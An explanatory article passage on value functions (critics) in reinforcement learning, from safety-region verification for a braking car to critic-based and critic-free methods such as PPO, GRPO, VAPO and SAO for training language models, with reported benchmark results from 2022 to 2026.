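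Formal verification can prove that a region is safe even if the learned function W that defines it doesn't equal the true safety value. The region contains every state where W is zero or positive. It is safe if, in each of these states, h is not negative and some action leads to another state in the region, because the agent can then stay there forever. For the car, the function "distance − v²/8" passes because full braking always raises it, though it is too cautious, requiring 50 m at 20 m/s. The function "distance − v²/12" fails. At 20 m/s and 34 m it is positive, but even full braking makes it negative before the car stops.

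Checking every state is hard for a large network. Chen and colleagues point out that training normally enforces such conditions only at sampled states, and that sum-of-squares programming, one standard proof method, involves problems that grow rapidly with the number of dimensions. For a filter that uses camera images, the proof would also need a reliable model of which images can follow each action. Any such proof applies only to the model. If ice halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop, and a border proved correct for a dry road is 40 m too close to the wall.

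## Value functions in the training of language models, 2022 to 2026

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, the programs behind chatbots. The methods of 2022 included a critic. Most of the methods that followed left it out, but in 2025 and 2026 several research groups tried to bring it back.

### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model itself is the policy. Adding a given token always leads to the same next state, so all the randomness comes from the policy. When the model uses tools, the next state can also depend on text that a search engine or another program adds.

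In mathematics and programming, the model usually receives a single reward at the end, which is 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if not. Researchers normally set γ to 1, so the value of a state is the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer. If a half-written solution has a value of 0.6, the model completes it correctly in 60% of attempts, though a stronger model might do so 95% of the time.

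### The critic in training from human feedback

In the standard method of 2022, people compared pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learned to predict which answer they preferred. PPO then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI and Anthropic used this method in 2022, as did Meta for Llama 2 in 2023. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) reports that PPO's critic was typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produced a single number. After each token, the critic estimated the score of the finished answer, and generalized advantage estimation turned these estimates into an advantage for every token.

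A critic as large as the policy takes up computing time as well as memory. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bringing Value Models Back* that it raises the computation per training round by 80%.

### A group average instead of a critic

In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

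advantage of answer i = reward of answer i − average reward of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, so each token gets an advantage of +0.5 in the correct answers and −0.5 in the wrong ones. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.5, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

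DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with GRPO in 2025, and its success made training without a critic popular. GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers in place of a critic's estimate, which avoids the errors of a badly trained critic. This average is fairly accurate even for small groups. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the average score of the other answers has a typical error of 0.19 in a group of eight and 0.13 in a group of 16.

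But the group average estimates only the value of the prompt, and GRPO uses it as the baseline for every token. In the corridor, this would be like estimating the value of B from four runs that start there and then using that estimate for A and C.

### Finding the faulty step

Shan and colleagues describe a model that had to find where two curves have parallel tangents. Its first steps were correct, and their critic gave the partial solution a value of 0.6. In step 4 the model rejected a valid solution, and the critic's estimate fell to 0.1. The final answer was wrong. In a group with two successes out of four, GRPO would give every token of this answer −0.5, including those in the correct steps.

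With a critic, each step's advantage depends on λ. With λ = 0, the advantage is the change in estimated value, so step 4, which lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.1, gets −0.5, and a step that leaves the value unchanged gets 0. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward minus the value before the step. Step 4 then gets −0.6, and the steps just after it get about −0.1, because the answer was already likely to fail. A correct step taken when the value was 0.6 also gets −0.6. These penalties average out over many answers, because 60% of those that pass through the same state succeed and give the step +0.4.

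With λ = 1, a critic therefore only reduces noise, but with a lower λ it also helps determine which steps get the credit.

### How accurate are the critics?

In tests for VinePPO (2024), Kazemnejad and colleagues found that the critics used with PPO barely beat chance when comparing alternative next steps. VinePPO replaces the critic with rollouts. From each of several points in an answer, the model finishes the solution a few times, and the average reward is the estimated value of that point. Shan and colleagues put the computation per round at 4.3 times that of PPO, with four continuations from each point.

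Rollouts can take little compute if the task is a game that a computer can simulate. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play games such as 2048 and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A model with 4 billion parameters took three to six seconds per move, so the researchers used random moves in the rollouts instead of the model's. The results have little noise, but they estimate the value of random play rather than the value of the model's own policy.

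In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the critic's estimates with the model's measured chance of success at nine points in each answer, which they found by having the model continue 128 times from each point. After the model claimed in one answer that an equation had only one solution, its measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Overall, the critic predicted the direction of such changes correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, so longer training didn't help.

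Unsuitable settings explain some of the poor results. λ is often set to 0.95 for robots. In a language model, that setting reduces the weight of the final reward to 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, and answers can run to thousands of tokens. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the DeepSeek-R1 report compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 for long answers. In their own test, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, a value of 0.999888 worked significantly better than 1. At that value, the final reward keeps 40% of its weight at the first token of the longest answers.

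Two methods from 2025 tried to correct these problems. VC-PPO trains the critic on answers from the initial model before reinforcement learning begins. It also sets λ to 1 in the critic's own targets, so the final reward reaches the first token at full strength. VAPO builds on this and adjusts the policy's λ to the length l of each answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With α = 1.5, for example, the first token keeps about 51% of the final reward's weight whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 10,000. VAPO did not consistently do better in later comparisons. On seven mathematics tests, Wang and colleagues measured average scores of 32.0% and 37.6% for two models trained with VAPO, compared with 35.4% and 38.5% for GRPO.

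### Critics that reason first

Shan and colleagues suspected that the critic's usual design was also at fault. An ordinary critic computes its estimate in one pass through the network, with a fixed number of steps. Some value functions need more sequential steps as the problem grows. Under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, no network of this kind can represent them, however large it is. This result concerns specially constructed problems, so it doesn't prove that critics fail on ordinary mathematics for the same reason.

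The researchers therefore tested critics of different sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the values of one fixed policy, training each size ten times. The ordinary critics had similar errors at every size, and results varied a lot between runs. A generative critic, which writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, was more accurate at every size and improved with size. It picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

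General ability alone did not make a good critic. GPT-5's estimates of an 8-billion-parameter model's chances of success had a typical error of 0.36, compared with 0.23 for a trained critic of that size. GPT-5 may be better at mathematics, but it lacks information about how often the smaller model makes mistakes. The critic's prompt therefore includes the policy's size and recent success rate.

The generative critic brought a modest gain in reinforcement learning. The average score on six mathematics tests was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.9% with VC-PPO and 50.0% with GRPO. The VC-PPO and GRPO figures are averages of three runs, but the researchers trained with the generative critic only once. The best VC-PPO run scored 51.2%. The generative critic also needed about 3.8 times as much computation per round as GRPO.

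### One rollout per prompt: the method used for GLM-5.2

Groups cause another problem when a model works as an agent, for example by repairing software over many turns. Some rollouts take much longer than others, so processors sit idle if each update has to wait for the slowest. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the model as rollouts arrive. With GRPO, a finished rollout still has to wait for the rest of its group, and it becomes more off-policy as the policy changes during the wait.

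Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use only one rollout per prompt. Their method, SAO, was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. A single rollout has no group average, so SAO brings back the critic. It works as follows:

1. The model produces a rollout, and the program records the probability of each token at the moment the model chooses it.
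2. The finished rollout goes straight to training, where the critic estimates the value at each of the model's tokens.
3. The program computes advantages with a λ that depends on length, as in VAPO. It skips text that came from tools, so the TD error at the end of one action uses the value at the start of the next.
4. For each token, the program divides the current probability by the recorded one. If the ratio is outside a fixed range, the token has no effect on the policy update. The range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for programming.
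5. For each batch of 128 rollouts, the program updates the policy once and the critic twice.

The rule in step 4 is stricter than PPO's clipping because it excludes any token whose probability has moved too far in either direction, regardless of the sign of its advantage.

Hou and colleagues also pretrain the critic on a large set of rollouts. During reinforcement learning, they freeze its attention layers, which had caused most of its instability, and train the other layers. They tested these choices on a model with 30 billion parameters, much smaller than GLM-5.2. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two mathematics tests.

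| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The version in the last row used the average of the eight most recent rewards for each prompt as its baseline. Its low scores suggest that training with single rollouts depends on a good critic. Estimating one value per turn instead of one per token also worked worse.

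On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 23.0% before this training, 27.0% after GRPO with the new clipping rule and 29.8% after SAO. The two methods differ by only 14 problems, and Hou and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

In mathematics, most of the improvement over standard GRPO came from the clipping rule:

| Test | Standard GRPO | GRPO with new clipping | SAO |
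|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

The new clipping added about 12 points on average, and replacing groups with single rollouts and a critic added another 4. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, so its column shows the last scores before the collapse. The critic may not account for all 4 points, because an SAO batch contains 128 different prompts, while a GRPO batch contains 16 prompts with eight answers each.

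Single rollouts also suit a model that learns while people use it, since each request normally gets only one answer. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the preferred style changed twice during training. The model recovered from each change faster with a critic than with an average of the last 128 rewards, which still included many rewards for the old style.

### Giving the critic more information

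Because the critic is used only in training, it can be given the solution to a problem that the policy has to solve without seeing it. Venkatraman and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with a model that solved Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time. An ordinary critic did worse than the group average, but a critic that also received the completed grid did better than both. The ordinary critic almost has to solve the puzzle itself to judge a move, while the other can compare the move with the solution.

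This does not bias the policy gradient, since a baseline may use any information that doesn't depend on the current action. But the critic must not receive the rest of the same answer or its reward. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the critic this information in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, and its training error fell to zero because the critic repeated the reward at every token. All the advantages would then be zero, so the policy would have nothing to learn from.

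If no solution is available, the critic can use other answers to the same prompt and their rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues gave it three such answers on a task of predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. The critic that saw these answers did better than the group average, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse.

Manvi and colleagues used up to 32 answers. In the middle third of an answer, where values are hardest to predict, this reduced the critic's squared error from 0.29 to 0.12. They then trained a small policy on 1,024 new answers and tested it on AIME 2025:

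| Method | λ | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 9.5% |
| GRPO | | 19.0% |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0.99 | 17.3% |
| PPO, informed critic | 0.99 | 16.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 0 | 11.5% |
| PPO, informed critic | 0 | 29.3% |

The better critic made little difference at λ = 0.99, where the final reward largely determines the advantages, but it raised the score well above GRPO's at λ = 0, where the advantages depend on the critic's estimates at every step.

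The comparison with GRPO is not quite equal, because the critic had already learned from a large collection of older answers, 32 per prompt, while GRPO used only the 1,024 new ones. The policy had just 1.7 billion parameters, and the critic stayed fixed while the policy trained. In a longer run, the critic would have to be updated as the policy changed.

### Changing how the critic learns

*Start Classifying* (2026) keeps the usual input to the PPO critic but replaces its squared-error loss with HL-Gauss, a classification loss that had worked well for Atari. With squared error, the critic was too optimistic about answers that later failed. On AIME 2024 problems, the average advantage was −0.60 for wrong answers and +0.23 for correct ones, so wrong answers influenced the policy much more than correct ones. With HL-Gauss, the two averages were about equally far from zero.

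The average score on five mathematics competitions rose from 15.9% with the ordinary critic to 18.7% with HL-Gauss. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, scored 16.0%. A simpler critic that classified states only as "success" or "failure" scored 15.5%, so classification alone doesn't explain the gain. The tests covered models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, all from the Qwen family.

Wang and colleagues changed how the critic represents a value. Their tracking critic adds up the effect of each token on the log-odds of success, ln(V/(1 − V)). By Bayes' rule, the true change after token a is

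change in log-odds = ln[P(a | success) / P(a | failure)]

where the two probabilities are those of the policy choosing a in answers that go on to succeed or fail. When the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.11. This means that the step is 13.5 times as common in failing answers as in successful ones. The critic still learns only from final rewards, so nothing guarantees that it finds the right change for each token.

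An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 45.9% on seven mathematics tests when trained with the tracking critic, compared with 37.5% with ordinary PPO and 38.5% with GRPO. It is not fully clear why the gain was so large. When Wang and colleagues trained both types of critic on the same policy with the same loss, the tracking critic correctly predicted the direction of value changes only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary one. During full training, the difference was about 4 to 7 percentage points.

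### Is a critic worth its cost?

Leaving out the critic is reasonable when answers are short, because the model can generate several answers to the same prompt with little computation, and their average reward gives a reliable baseline from the first training step. A critic has to improve on this baseline by enough to justify its computation, which could instead go into more answers or longer training.

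*Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence for this view. It reproduced SAO with a 4-billion-parameter model but without pretraining the critic, because the original pretrained critic is not public. When the model solved mathematics problems in a single turn, GRPO led the critic-based method by 9.9 points after 100 training steps and by 1.7 after 500. When the model could run programs over several turns, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps, but the critic-based method led by 1.4 after 500.

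For the first 30 to 36 steps, the critic's predictions were worse than always guessing the average return. But in the single-turn task, the model with the critic began to fall behind GRPO during training only after about step 50, so a badly trained critic can't be the whole explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest that giving each token separate credit helps little in a single-turn solution. Over several turns, one final reward covers a plan, several tool calls and possibly a late mistake, and a critic can help judge each one separately.

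Most studies that favour critics do not test GRPO with the same computing power. In the Sudoku experiment, the runs with a critic used six machines and those without used four. Venkatraman and colleagues matched the number of rollouts instead of the computation, and they ran each method only two or three times on models with 4 billion parameters. No published comparison shows how much the critic contributed to GLM-5.2, which is 25 times as large as the model in Hou and colleagues' tests.

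A developer can also start with group averages and bring in the critic later. Bai and colleagues do this by switching to the critic once it passes two accuracy tests. With this change, their method matched or beat GRPO early in training and did better later on. Venkatraman and colleagues mix the two baselines instead:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average reward of the other answers + ρ × critic's value

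The weight ρ starts at 0, and the program adjusts it after each batch according to how well the two estimates predicted the rewards. The mixture did better than an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It did better than the group average alone on two of them, about the same on one, and worse on Sudoku.
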